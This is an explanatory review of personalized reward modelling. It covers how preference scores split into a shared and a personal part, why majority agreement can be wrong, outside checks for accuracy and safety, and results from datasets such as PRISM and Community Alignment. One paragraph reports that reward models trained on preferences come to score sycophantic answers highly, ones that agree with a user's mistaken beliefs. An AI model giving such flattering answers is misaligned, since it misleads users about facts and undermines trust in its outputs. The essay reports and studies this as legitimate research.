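The highest accuracy, 75.94%, came from a general model that received no information about the user. The personalized models did worse, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. The benchmark has only one question per user and no past choices, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt VPL and PAL to use a description of the user, and they trained both on a different dataset. The base model also affected accuracy. A Bradley–Terry model built on a smaller Llama model reached between 69% and 71% without a profile.

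Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09% when it received the criteria, so the hard part is working out what the person needs. However, this test was unusually easy because the same model had written the answers from the same criteria. Ma and colleagues also found that general models became less accurate when given the user's earlier posts directly. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first predicted the criteria from the posts.

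A model with no information about the user would score about 50% if the answers differed only in ways that depended on the user. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to an overlap between personal criteria and general good advice, such as talking to one's supervisor. The rejected answers' lower general ratings probably contributed, and style may have too. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. The team takes this result as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, since paraphrasing the answers hardly changed the reward models' accuracy, but it still means that 50% is too low a baseline.

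### What a person likes, would want and would benefit from

The criteria in Personalized RewardBench come from what people wrote that they wanted, so the benchmark may still measure preference in a different form. The doctoral student's post describes circumstances, such as a loss of interest in the research, but it also asks for particular kinds of advice. An answer gets credit for addressing the criteria whether or not following its advice would improve the student's life. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that people may be unsure what they need or leave something out. Someone who doesn't know that fasting is risky with insulin won't ask for the answer to cover low blood sugar.

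A stated need is better evidence of how good an answer is for a particular user than a choice between two answers. The asker wrote it before seeing either answer, so a confident tone or an attractive layout could not have influenced it. But askers can be wrong about what would help them.

A more basic difficulty is that the view is empty if c can contain anything. Once "likes short answers" counts as part of someone's situation, q(x, y, c) can reproduce any user-conditioned score, just as a reliability that changes from pair to pair can reproduce any choices. The view therefore has to exclude from c whether someone likes the response itself. It can't reasonably exclude people's goals, because the same running advice serves someone who wants to finish a marathon differently from someone who just wants to sleep better. User-relative quality therefore still depends partly on what people want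 from life.

Three things that are easy to confuse come apart if Omar injects insulin and wants to lose weight before his sister's wedding next month.

- **What he likes.** He picks a plan that has him fast until evening, because it promises quick results and he doesn't know about the danger.
- **What he would want if informed.** Once he understands the risk, he would rather have a very strict diet under a doctor's supervision. He knows it will exhaust him and that he will probably regain the weight, but he cares a great deal about the photographs.
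- **What serves him.** A slower plan that he can keep up, with his doctor adjusting the insulin, would do more for his health and comfort over the next few years.

Some people would dispute that the slower plan serves Omar best. On some theories of well-being, what benefits a person is what they would want if fully informed, so the strict diet would be better for him. On others, health and comfort count regardless of what he wants. The formula q(x, y, c) is compatible with either kind of theory, so whoever decides what q rewards has to judge what is good for people.

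The three also need different evidence. Omar's label shows only what he likes. Explaining the risk and asking him again gives better evidence of his informed preference. To learn what benefits him, a developer would have to check what happens after he acts on the advice.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. The team gave 126 people mathematics and trivia questions with step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, participants chose which of two plans they thought would help them more, then worked with one of the two, assigned at random. The team measured participants' accuracy and speed, correcting for differences in skill. The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

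Participants also did about equally well with the plans they had preferred and those they had rejected. If they had known which plan suited them, they should have done better with the one they preferred. Shorter plans and plans that repeated words from the question were more popular, but these features did not predict success. The tasks were narrow, and success is much easier to measure in trivia than in a diet or a career. Still, participants had tried to choose plans that would help, and their choices were poor evidence of which plans helped.

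### Changing circumstances and tastes separately

A developer can test whether a score depends on users' circumstances or their tastes by changing one while holding the other fixed. For example, the two answers about losing weight could be scored for four people. Two are healthy and two inject insulin, and in each pair one person likes bold advice and the other likes conventional advice. The table uses invented numbers to show how much higher the fasting answer might score than the answer about regular meals under each hypothesis.

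| Person | Score follows circumstances | Score follows taste |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, likes bold advice | 1 | 2 |
| Healthy, likes conventional advice | 1 | −2 |
| Injects insulin, likes bold advice | −3 | 2 |
| Injects insulin, likes conventional advice | −3 | −2 |

To run the test on a reward model, the developer would first add a line saying that the user injects insulin, while keeping the user's past choices the same. The developer would then keep the facts the same and replace the choices with those of someone with different tastes. If the score measures user-relative quality, the score gap should change in the first step but not in the second. Kim and Kim's method of inverting a user's choices resembles the second step, although they used it to detect whether the model responded to the person at all.

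The taste has to be one that doesn't affect the outcome. A dislike of breakfast would be a bad choice, because someone who dislikes breakfast will find it easier to keep to a fasting plan. The plan therefore works better for them, which makes the dislike a relevant circumstance as well as a taste.

A similar test works on annotators. Nadia and Omar could judge the same pairs of answers twice, once for a commuter with ten minutes to read and once for a student with an exam. If both choose short answers for the commuter and long ones for the student, their original disagreement probably came from their own situations. If they still disagree when judging for the same person, differences in taste or reliability are a better explanation. The descriptions of the commuter and the student should contain only facts, since a request for a short answer would tell the annotators what to pick.

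Circumstances and tastes are harder to separate in real life because both can change at once. Someone who learns that they have diabetes, for example, may also stop enjoying advice about desserts. A researcher could check for a change in taste by comparing the person's choices on unrelated prompts, such as birthday messages, before and after the diagnosis. Even then, the choices would show only that the person's judgments respond to their circumstances. To find out whether those judgments are right, the researcher would need to measure outcomes, as Balepur and colleagues did.

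## The view that the score has a shared part and a personal part

The three views so far each give the whole score a single meaning. A natural compromise is to divide the score in two:

r(x, y, u) = q(x, y) + d(x, y, u).

The shared term q is the same for everyone, and the personal term d is whatever remains for person u. This split is appealing because correctness could go into q and taste into d. An answer about South Africa's president would gain points with everyone for naming the right person, and a few more with Nadia for being short. The quality reading would then be true of q, and the descriptive reading would be true of d.

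Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, model people's choices between pairs of items, such as which of two arguments is more convincing, using a common part and a personal part. In their example of books, every book has a value common to all readers, and a reader's personal term depends on things like how closely they agree with science fiction fans' ranking of science fiction novels. Modelling each part improved their predictions of the other. The common part also gives a sensible first guess for a user who has supplied few choices. Simpson and Gurevych call it the "consensus" of the crowd, which claims less than calling it quality.

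### The split needs a convention

Suppose three people compare responses A and B, and their total scores favour A by 2, 2 and −1, so the third person prefers B. If the shared part of the gap is 1, the personal parts are 1, 1 and −2. If the shared part is 2, the personal parts are 0, 0 and −3, and if it is 0, the whole gap is personal. The totals are the same in each case, so the model always predicts that the first two people pick A 88% of the time and the third picks it 27% of the time. In general, a developer can add any amount to a response's shared score and subtract the same amount from everyone's personal score without changing any prediction, so neither more data nor held-out accuracy can show which split is right.

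The developer therefore has to add a convention. A common one is that the personal terms for each response sum to zero, which makes q the average score across the people sampled. Here A's shared advantage is (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1. If one of the first two people leaves, it halves to (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, although the responses and the remaining people's preferences haven't changed.

Other conventions give other numbers.

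| Convention | Shared gap with three people | Shared gap after one of the first two leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Personal gaps sum to zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| One pooled score fitted to everyone's choices | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Smallest total of the squared shared gap and the average squared personal gap | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The pooled figure is below 1 because pooling averages the probabilities of picking A and then converts the result into a gap. Barreto and colleagues liken pooled training to assuming a single user with the population's average preference, and the generic user in P-RLHF is much the same. The last row simplifies the convention used in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), which also weights people in proportion to how many labels they supply.

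A defender of the split could reply that any estimate changes with the sample. The average height of three people also changes when one of them leaves, but that doesn't make average height a convention. This is fair, but q is then an estimate of the average preference in some population, and the developer still has to choose which one, such as the annotators, the product's current users or all adults. If many more people like the third person started using the product, the average could swing to B, and it would be strange to say that B had become the better answer.

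Changing which annotators are included can make a large difference in real data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently. The majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent annotators is easier to justify than removing someone at random, and the new verdicts may well be better. But thinking so depends on a judgment about which annotators to trust, and that judgment doesn't come from the average.

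### A shared belief can be false

The three gaps could come from a factual question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large historic city in the state.

Suppose response A names Philadelphia and response B names Harrisburg, the correct answer. If all three annotators believe the answer is Philadelphia and each favours A by 2, the shared gap is 2 and every personal gap is zero. The split is clean, but q favours the false answer. If the third annotator knows the answer is Harrisburg, the gaps could be 2, 2 and −1 as before. The shared term still favours Philadelphia by 1, and the third annotator's correct belief is counted in the personal term, which was meant to capture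 taste.

Taste can end up in the shared term too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people prefer more assertive responses, and that assertiveness also distorts their judgments about whether a response contains errors. If everyone likes a confident tone, the preference for it is part of q. An attitude therefore belongs to q or d depending on how widely people share it, regardless of whether it is a belief or a taste.

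*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts scores learned from preferences with scores from a test of correctness, such as a program that checks proofs. A proof checker that gives wrong proofs high scores is badly built. But if annotators like responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief, a reward model that scores those responses highly has learned what it was trained to learn, so the high scores aren't a fault in the training.

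### When agreement is good evidence

One can defend the split more carefully by treating agreement as evidence of correctness rather than as the same thing. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each person is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

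The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward and each person gets 70% of them right. The other 20% are misleading, like the one about Philadelphia, and each person gets only 30% of those right. One person is then right 62% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right about 80% of the time, and adding more people can't raise that above 80%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong on every misleading question.

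A majority vote can even be less accurate than the average voter. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to place paintings in price ranges. For a $100,000 painting, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly calling it expensive, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that most paintings are cheap, and the vote counted that shared knowledge repeatedly.

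*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in preference labels. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two responses, and other people or language models review the label. If a reviewer approves a correct label 90% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time, each approval triples the odds that the label is correct, so five approvals raise the probability from 50% to 99.6%. But if all the reviewers favour length, they may approve this label 90% of the time whether or not it is correct, in which case five approvals leave the probability at 50%. Yang and colleagues prove that if reviewers share a lasting bias, a method that treats their reviews as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

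Agreement is good evidence for an answer when people usually get that kind of question right and reach the answer in different ways. Agreement among three pharmacists who each consulted a different reference book is better evidence than agreement among thirty people who read the same headline. The shared term doesn't show how people reached their views, so a gap of 2 could come from either group.

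Prelec and colleagues asked people to answer a question and also to predict how others would answer it. Their method selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered, so "no" got more votes than predicted. Across 490 questions the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting, and on state capitals 48% fewer. However, ordinary preference data don't include such predictions, and the method needs at least some people who know the right answer, so it fails if all three annotators think Philadelphia is the capital.

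### Checking accuracy separately

The alternative is to stop looking for correctness inside the preference score. A developer can test each response for accuracy and safety by some other means, reject those that fail, and use the personal score only to rank the rest:

deliver the response with the highest r(x, y, u) among those that pass the check.

In an additive split, a large enough personal term outweighs any shared term. If correctness is worth 1 point and Omar's liking for a confident but wrong answer about a dose is worth 2, he gets the wrong answer. A check for correctness would exclude that answer even if his liking were worth 200 points, but he could still get a correct answer in the confident tone he likes.

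The check must be based on something other than people's preferences, such as a reference work, a calculation, a run of the code or an expert's review. If a company asks the same annotators to vote on whether each response is accurate, the answer "Philadelphia" will pass. For a birthday message there is little to check, so almost everything passes and the personal score almost entirely determines the result. A safety check may also need facts about the user, as in the fasting plan example.

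### The missing caveat

The hardest cases for this arrangement are answers that are accurate but incomplete. Suppose Nadia asks how much paracetamol she can take for a headache. The usual limit for an adult is two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Nadia's score | Every statement is true | Safe to follow as written |
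|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two tablets, at least four hours apart | 3 | Yes | No |
| The same, plus "no more than eight in 24 hours" | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| The full leaflet | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who followed the first answer around the clock could take 12 tablets in a day, two at a time. A check that looks up each statement would pass this answer, and Nadia would then get it because it has the higher score for her. The check has to cover what a reader would do or believe after reading the whole answer. The first answer fails that check, so Nadia gets the second, which scores half a point lower for her and is a few words longer.

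An additive score can easily rank the unsafe answer higher here. If the shared term adds 0.5 for including the caveat and Nadia's personal term subtracts 1, the answer without the caveat scores 0.5 higher. Tripling the weight of the shared term would fix this for Nadia, but someone with a strong enough dislike of caveats would still get the unsafe answer.

But it is hard to decide which caveats the check should require, because there is always another one. Some cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and people with liver disease may need a lower limit. If the check requires every caveat, only the leaflet passes and Nadia's preference for brevity has no effect, but if it requires too few, answers that could hurt her will pass. The choice depends on how likely a reader is to be misled and how bad the result would be. This is a judgment about quality, although a much smaller one than a full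 ranking, since the developer only has to decide which answers are good enough.

Answers that pass the quality check can still differ in quality. Ma and colleagues revised 156 of the pairs in Personalized RewardBench so that every answer met their standard, but the rejected answers still had lower general ratings than the chosen ones. A system that ranks only by personal score after the check can therefore pick a lower-quality answer without anyone noticing.

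Nadia can't knowingly decline a warning she has never seen, which weakens the objection that she is an adult who prefers short answers and should decide for herself. The objection is much stronger if she is a nurse who knows the daily limit, or if she has read the warning and asked not to see it again. In either case, the first answer may be fine for her.

### Who sets the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues made the best-known proposal for limits on personalization in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), which develops a framework from *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). They want people to be able to adapt language models to their own values and needs, partly because feedback from fewer than 100 people would otherwise shape a model for everyone, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". But they expect unlimited personalization to reinforce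 people's biases, expose private information and divide societies.

One proposal has three tiers, and no lower tier can override a higher one. The law rules out some things for everybody, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own policy, so they might differ on whether to allow a model with far-left or far-right values. Users control whatever is left, including style and reading level. This has the same structure as a check followed by a personal ranking, since a user's preference applies only to what the upper tiers permit.

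The tiers concern legality, harm and company policy, and accuracy has no tier of its own. The answer without the daily limit is probably legal, so whether Nadia can have it depends on the company. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit personalization as long as it doesn't harm other people. On that principle alone, an omission that endangers only Nadia would be allowed. Their division also assumes that style is fairly safe to leave to users, but shortening an answer changes its style and can change its accuracy.

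Coyne recommends separate training pipelines, in which people with medical knowledge could judge whether the daily limit is missing while Nadia judges the length. He cites evidence that labels for separate aspects of a response work better than one overall label. He leaves open how much each judgment should count when they conflict, and notes that any single reward score already contains some weighting, whether or not anyone chose it.

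An outside check is one possible weighting, which gives accuracy absolute priority up to a threshold and no special weight above it. Coyne suggests asking whether the weighting should be set by designers, by evidence or by a representative public. Evidence could show how often people exceed the paracetamol limit after reading each answer, but somebody would still have to decide how many overdoses are too many to accept in exchange for a shorter reply.

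## Whether real preference data contain stable individual differences

Nadia and Omar are invented, and most of the experiments so far used simulated users whose tastes differed by design. To find out whether real people differ this way, researchers need data that record who made each choice. They also need enough choices from each person to find a pattern in some of those choices and test it on the rest.

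### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM is one of the few datasets that meet these conditions. Kirk and colleagues describe its design in *PRISM-X*. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

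Each participant filled in a survey and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then held several conversations with language models, some on any topic they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial issue. In the opening turn they wrote a prompt and rated replies from up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, and they rated two more replies at each later turn. To limit the effect of length, the team instructed the models to stay under 50 words. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

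Community Alignment, a 2026 dataset, is larger. It has about 233,000 comparisons in several languages from some 15,000 people in five countries.

PRISM's ratings vary a lot from person to person. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026), a paper on tracking preferences that change over time, mentions that the same response can score 85 from one person and 40 from another. Some of this variation probably comes from how people use the slider. If the first person's ratings average 80 and the second's average 45, each score is only 5 points from that person's average. The averages alone aren't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to the slider, because participants also wrote their own prompts and saw replies from different models.

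Because reward models learn from pairs, they are mostly unaffected by differences in how people use a rating scale. If Nadia rates two replies 85 and 75 while Omar rates them 40 and 30, both prefer the first, and the pairs don't record the 45-point gap between their ratings. But scale use can still matter if researchers drop pairs with similar ratings. Ryan and colleagues discard pairs whose PRISM ratings differ by less than 10%, which removes more data from people who only use a narrow part of the slider.

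### Removing the personal term

Eldagla and colleagues designed reward basis decomposition (RBD), published in November 2026, to separate what a population shares from what varies between individuals. An existing pooled reward model turns each prompt and response into a vector e(x, y) of 4,096 numbers. RBD then computes

r(x, y, u) = v · e(x, y) + d_u · e(x, y).

Everyone shares the list of weights v, and d_u is the difference between person u's weights and v. As in LoRe, all of these lists are mixtures of a few basis directions (1 to 20 in the experiments). Unlike LoRe, RBD allows negative weights, so one person can like what another dislikes even with a single basis direction. Penalties on the size of v and d_u determine how the model splits the score between them. After training, the team can set every d_u to zero and see how much held-out accuracy falls.

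The Community Alignment experiment used 200 participants who had judged English responses, with a median of 225 pairs each. The existing reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and RBD about 67.0%. Removing the personal terms changed RBD's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so essentially all of the improvement came from the shared term. The result was the same without the penalty on the personal terms, and among the 37 participants with at least 250 pairs.

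The PRISM analysis covered 1,029 participants, each of whom had supplied far fewer pairs. Weights fitted to one participant predicted that person's held-out choices no better than weights fitted to another randomly chosen participant.

The team also extended the Community Alignment model to 60 people who were not in its training data. They kept the shared term fixed and fitted only a personal term for each person. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

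| Pairs from each new person | Shared term only | With a fitted personal term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

With five pairs, the personal term seems to have fitted noise. With more pairs it did less harm, but it never helped.

### What RBD could and could not have found

A method that can't detect personal preferences would produce the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 artificial users, each made to like some of ten concepts and dislike others. All the users judged the same responses. In one test, a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%.

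They also planted preferences in PRISM itself. They erased any existing preference along one direction in the vectors and added an artificial one, so that two groups wanted opposite things. In that respect the data resembled the two-user datasets of earlier experiments. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind.

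The planted preferences were easy to find in some respects. The weakest one in PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between a chosen and a rejected response, and the team reports no results for anything weaker except no preference at all. Real preferences could be much weaker. Even with the artificial users, RBD matched only about half of them to their own planted preferences, although it predicted most of their choices.

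The vectors may also have caused the null result. They come from a pooled reward model, and Barreto and colleagues found that pooled training can lose features that some people like and others dislike. If the vectors don't represent irony, for example, no set of weights can express a taste for it. The planted preferences don't test this, because the team defined them as directions in the same vector space.

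A third possibility is that people with different preferences also write different prompts. If students like Omar mostly ask about exams and commuters like Nadia mostly ask quick practical questions, a pooled model can learn to score long answers higher for exam questions and short answers higher for practical ones. It would then predict both people's choices without a personal term, even if Omar and Nadia would disagree about the same prompt.

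Eldagla and colleagues tested a single underlying reward model, and they accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. Their null result shows only that this method did not recover individual preferences from these data.

### What the participants had in common

The shared weights were stable across people. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted the shared weights separately to each. Weights from one half predicted the other half's held-out choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when the weights came from the same half as the choices.

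To find out what these weights reward, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in one respect, such as how confident they sounded. They then averaged the differences between the paired responses' vectors to get a direction for each concept. Seven of the 11 concepts lined up with the shared weights more closely than chance would explain. After the team removed what the weights had in common with the original reward model, five remained: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Factuality was one of the two that dropped out. Length didn't explain the choices, since always picking the response with more words was right only 50.8% of the time.

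These labels are uncertain. All the alignments were weak, between 0.03 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. When a different language model wrote the example pairs from the same instructions, the direction for repetition was nearly unrelated to the original and slightly reversed. The two halves of the population also had quite different weights, although they ranked responses almost identically. The evidence that participants agreed about many responses is therefore stronger than the evidence about which quality they agreed on.

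Shared weights learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model and 70.5% for weights learned from Community Alignment itself. Weights shared by everyone in one dataset can therefore predict choices in another dataset less accurately than a general reward model does.

### A formatting error that looked like accuracy

Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's published code for comparison and found a fault in how it prepared the data. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list. When it converted these to the language model's input format, it added square brackets, quotation marks and commas to the rejected responses, so a model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets.

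With this fault, held-out accuracy was about 0.98. After the team formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 0.59, the same as that of the reward model LoRe had started from. Testing on held-out data had not revealed the fault because the test pairs had the same brackets as the training pairs. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published accuracies.

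The second error was that the code loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead of the existing reward model's scoring weights, which LoRe's basis is meant to stay close to. Correcting both errors changed the comparison without changing the method. LoRe still overfitted on Community Alignment, where it reached 99.5% accuracy on its training pairs and about 61% on held-out ones.

The correction removes some of the strongest evidence that real users differ in ways a low-rank model can learn. It doesn't show that LoRe can't work in principle, and a version with better regularization (stronger limits on fitting noise) might do better. An accuracy of 98% should have looked suspicious even without the correction, since people don't agree with their own earlier choices that often.

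### Selecting pairs that people might dispute

When most people prefer the same response, knowing who is judging can't help much in predicting the choice. Ryan and colleagues therefore built PersonalRewardBench from pairs of responses that seemed open to dispute. They applied three filters to data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models.

The team kept only people with at least five pairs. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove prompts on which reasonable people would not disagree, such as a request to sort a list of numbers. This filter was right on 83% of the examples the team had labeled by hand. Finally, five language models judged each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which all five agreed. This left 1,338 of Chatbot Arena's 33,000 pairs, from 131 people, and 16,705 pairs in PRISM, from about 720 people.

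The table shows the percentage of choices that methods built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted correctly. Unlike the language model judge, the pooled reward model was trained on these datasets.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Judge with a persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge with selected past choices | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Judge with both | 62.0 | 57.0 |
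| Pooled reward model | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Reward model with a persona | 72.2 | 64.0 |

SynthesizeMe, the method that writes personas and selects past choices as examples, clearly improved the judge's accuracy on PRISM. The gain came from the past choices, since the persona alone did not help. This is some evidence that a person's earlier choices help predict later ones. However, the examples could also have given the judge information about what PRISM participants like in general. Testing the judge with another participant's choices would have checked this.

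On PRISM, an 8-billion-parameter pooled reward model with no information about the person scored 64.3%, compared with 58.2% for VPL and 54.2% for PAL. The pooled model had an advantage because it trained on the unfiltered datasets. Even so, learning what this population tends to like helped more than the personalization in VPL or PAL. Adding a persona to the pooled model improved it by less than the margin of error.

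Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, reached a similar result on PRISM with a different test. For people outside the training data, a pooled model predicted 64.5% of choices and the best of seven personalized models predicted 62.7%. But a second pooled model, which averaged its score over every token in a response, predicted only 59.2%. Accuracy therefore depended more on how the pooled model was built than on whether the best model was personalized.

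The benchmark's filters don't establish that people disagree about the remaining pairs. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so most pairs have only one person's choice. Five language models may disagree about a pair because it divides people, or because the two responses are about equally good. In the second case, the filter would leave mostly nearly random choices, and no information about the person would help predict them.

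Ryan and colleagues found a more direct sign of individual differences. They asked a language model whether each PRISM persona strongly matched what a participant had written beforehand about their wishes for AI. With the largest Llama model, 56% of personas matched the right participant's statement, while 46% to 47% matched a random participant's. The difference is small, and some of it may come from the topics people chose to discuss.

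### How much room a dataset leaves

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how much personalization could help before building a personalized model. They call this the room for personalization. Its lower limit is the accuracy of a pooled reward model, and its upper limit depends on how consistent each person is.

Self-agreement can be lower than this upper limit on accuracy. Someone who picks A 80% of the time gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts A for this person is right 80% of the time. If the pooled model is already right 75% of the time, personalization can improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

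Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. In the Reddit data, the five human annotators who labeled the most examples chose between summaries. In Personal-LLM, the eight "users" are existing reward models.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
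|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, where users disagreed about nearly every pair of responses. It added little on the Reddit summaries, the only dataset with real people, where almost all the methods performed about equally well. However, that dataset had only five annotators, far too few to represent people in general.

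Average accuracy can also hide a user for whom personalization matters a great deal. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so a pooled model did badly for that user but well on average. A separate reward model for this user fixed the problem, but a model that combined shared and personal training only partly fixed it. A test on PRISM that reports a single accuracy across all users could miss a few people like this.

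Dong and colleagues did not measure PRISM, which they consider too small for modeling individual annotators. They also had no repeated labels for the Reddit data, so the upper limit there is unknown. The simulated users are perfectly consistent, so they are a poor guide to how much personalization could improve predictions for real people.

### People who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently individuals rated exchanges in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

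Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference. In one of these, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team attributed another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. For example, someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

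These proportions describe only cases the team had selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM ratings are meaningless. Participants' choices may also be more consistent than their ratings. In the opening turn, participants saw up to four replies together, and a greeting that seems fine next to three dull ones may seem poor next to a livelier one. A participant could then rate the same greeting differently without changing their mind about which of two greetings is better.

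In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's judgments of how harmful prompts are, a person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent people were, so a developer could not use a survey of such traits to screen for consistency.

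Conditioning a reward model on a person can't recover a stable preference if the person doesn't have one. If someone's rating of a greeting changes at random, a personal term fitted to the first rating will mispredict the next. This could explain why RBD did worse with five pairs from a new person than with none, although sampling noise would have the same effect.

A model can also misidentify what people disagree about, even when their choices are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose Nadia and Omar agree that one reply to a grieving person is kinder and another has more useful facts. If Nadia takes "helpful" to mean supportive and Omar takes it to mean informative, they will pick different replies even though they agree about both.

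A user-conditioned model would then learn how each person understood the question, as with the vague instructions that Coyne describes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question in such cases instead of personalizing the model. They illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is in PRISM, where people had no guidelines and were free to interpret the scale differently.

### Asking the same people two years later

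*PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, tested personalization on the people who had supplied the data. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four models about four topics, without knowing which model was which, and then ranked and rated the models.

All four models were versions of Llama. The first was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter version, and the second was trained further on everyone's PRISM preferences together. The third was trained with P-DPO, which adds a learned vector for each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt, based on either demographics or a summary of their past preferences, and some participants got a larger version of that model.

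| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual training (P-DPO) | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM, whether pooled or individual. Participants rated the individually trained model about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model, a small but statistically significant difference. The two models did not differ significantly in the rankings participants gave after whole conversations. Participants would have paid 43 cents a week more for the individually trained model than for the ordinary one, and 33 cents a week more for the pooled model than for the ordinary one.

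This is some of the best evidence for stable individual differences, because the small gain lasted two years and the judges were the real users. As in RBD, the shared part is much larger than the individual part. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the topics and style of their prompts, in which case the gain from individual training underestimates how much people differ.

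Participants' stated preferences seemed more stable than the small gain suggests. When the team showed participants their own statements from 2023, 92% agreed that these still described their preferences. But this is weak evidence that their preferences are distinctive, because people may agree with almost any sensible statement about AI, such as that it should be accurate and polite. The team did not show them other people's statements for comparison.

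Length explains part of the preference for the trained models. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose a reply. After the team adjusted for length, the individually trained model still had a significant advantage over the ordinary one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model also did poorly largely because its replies were shorter.

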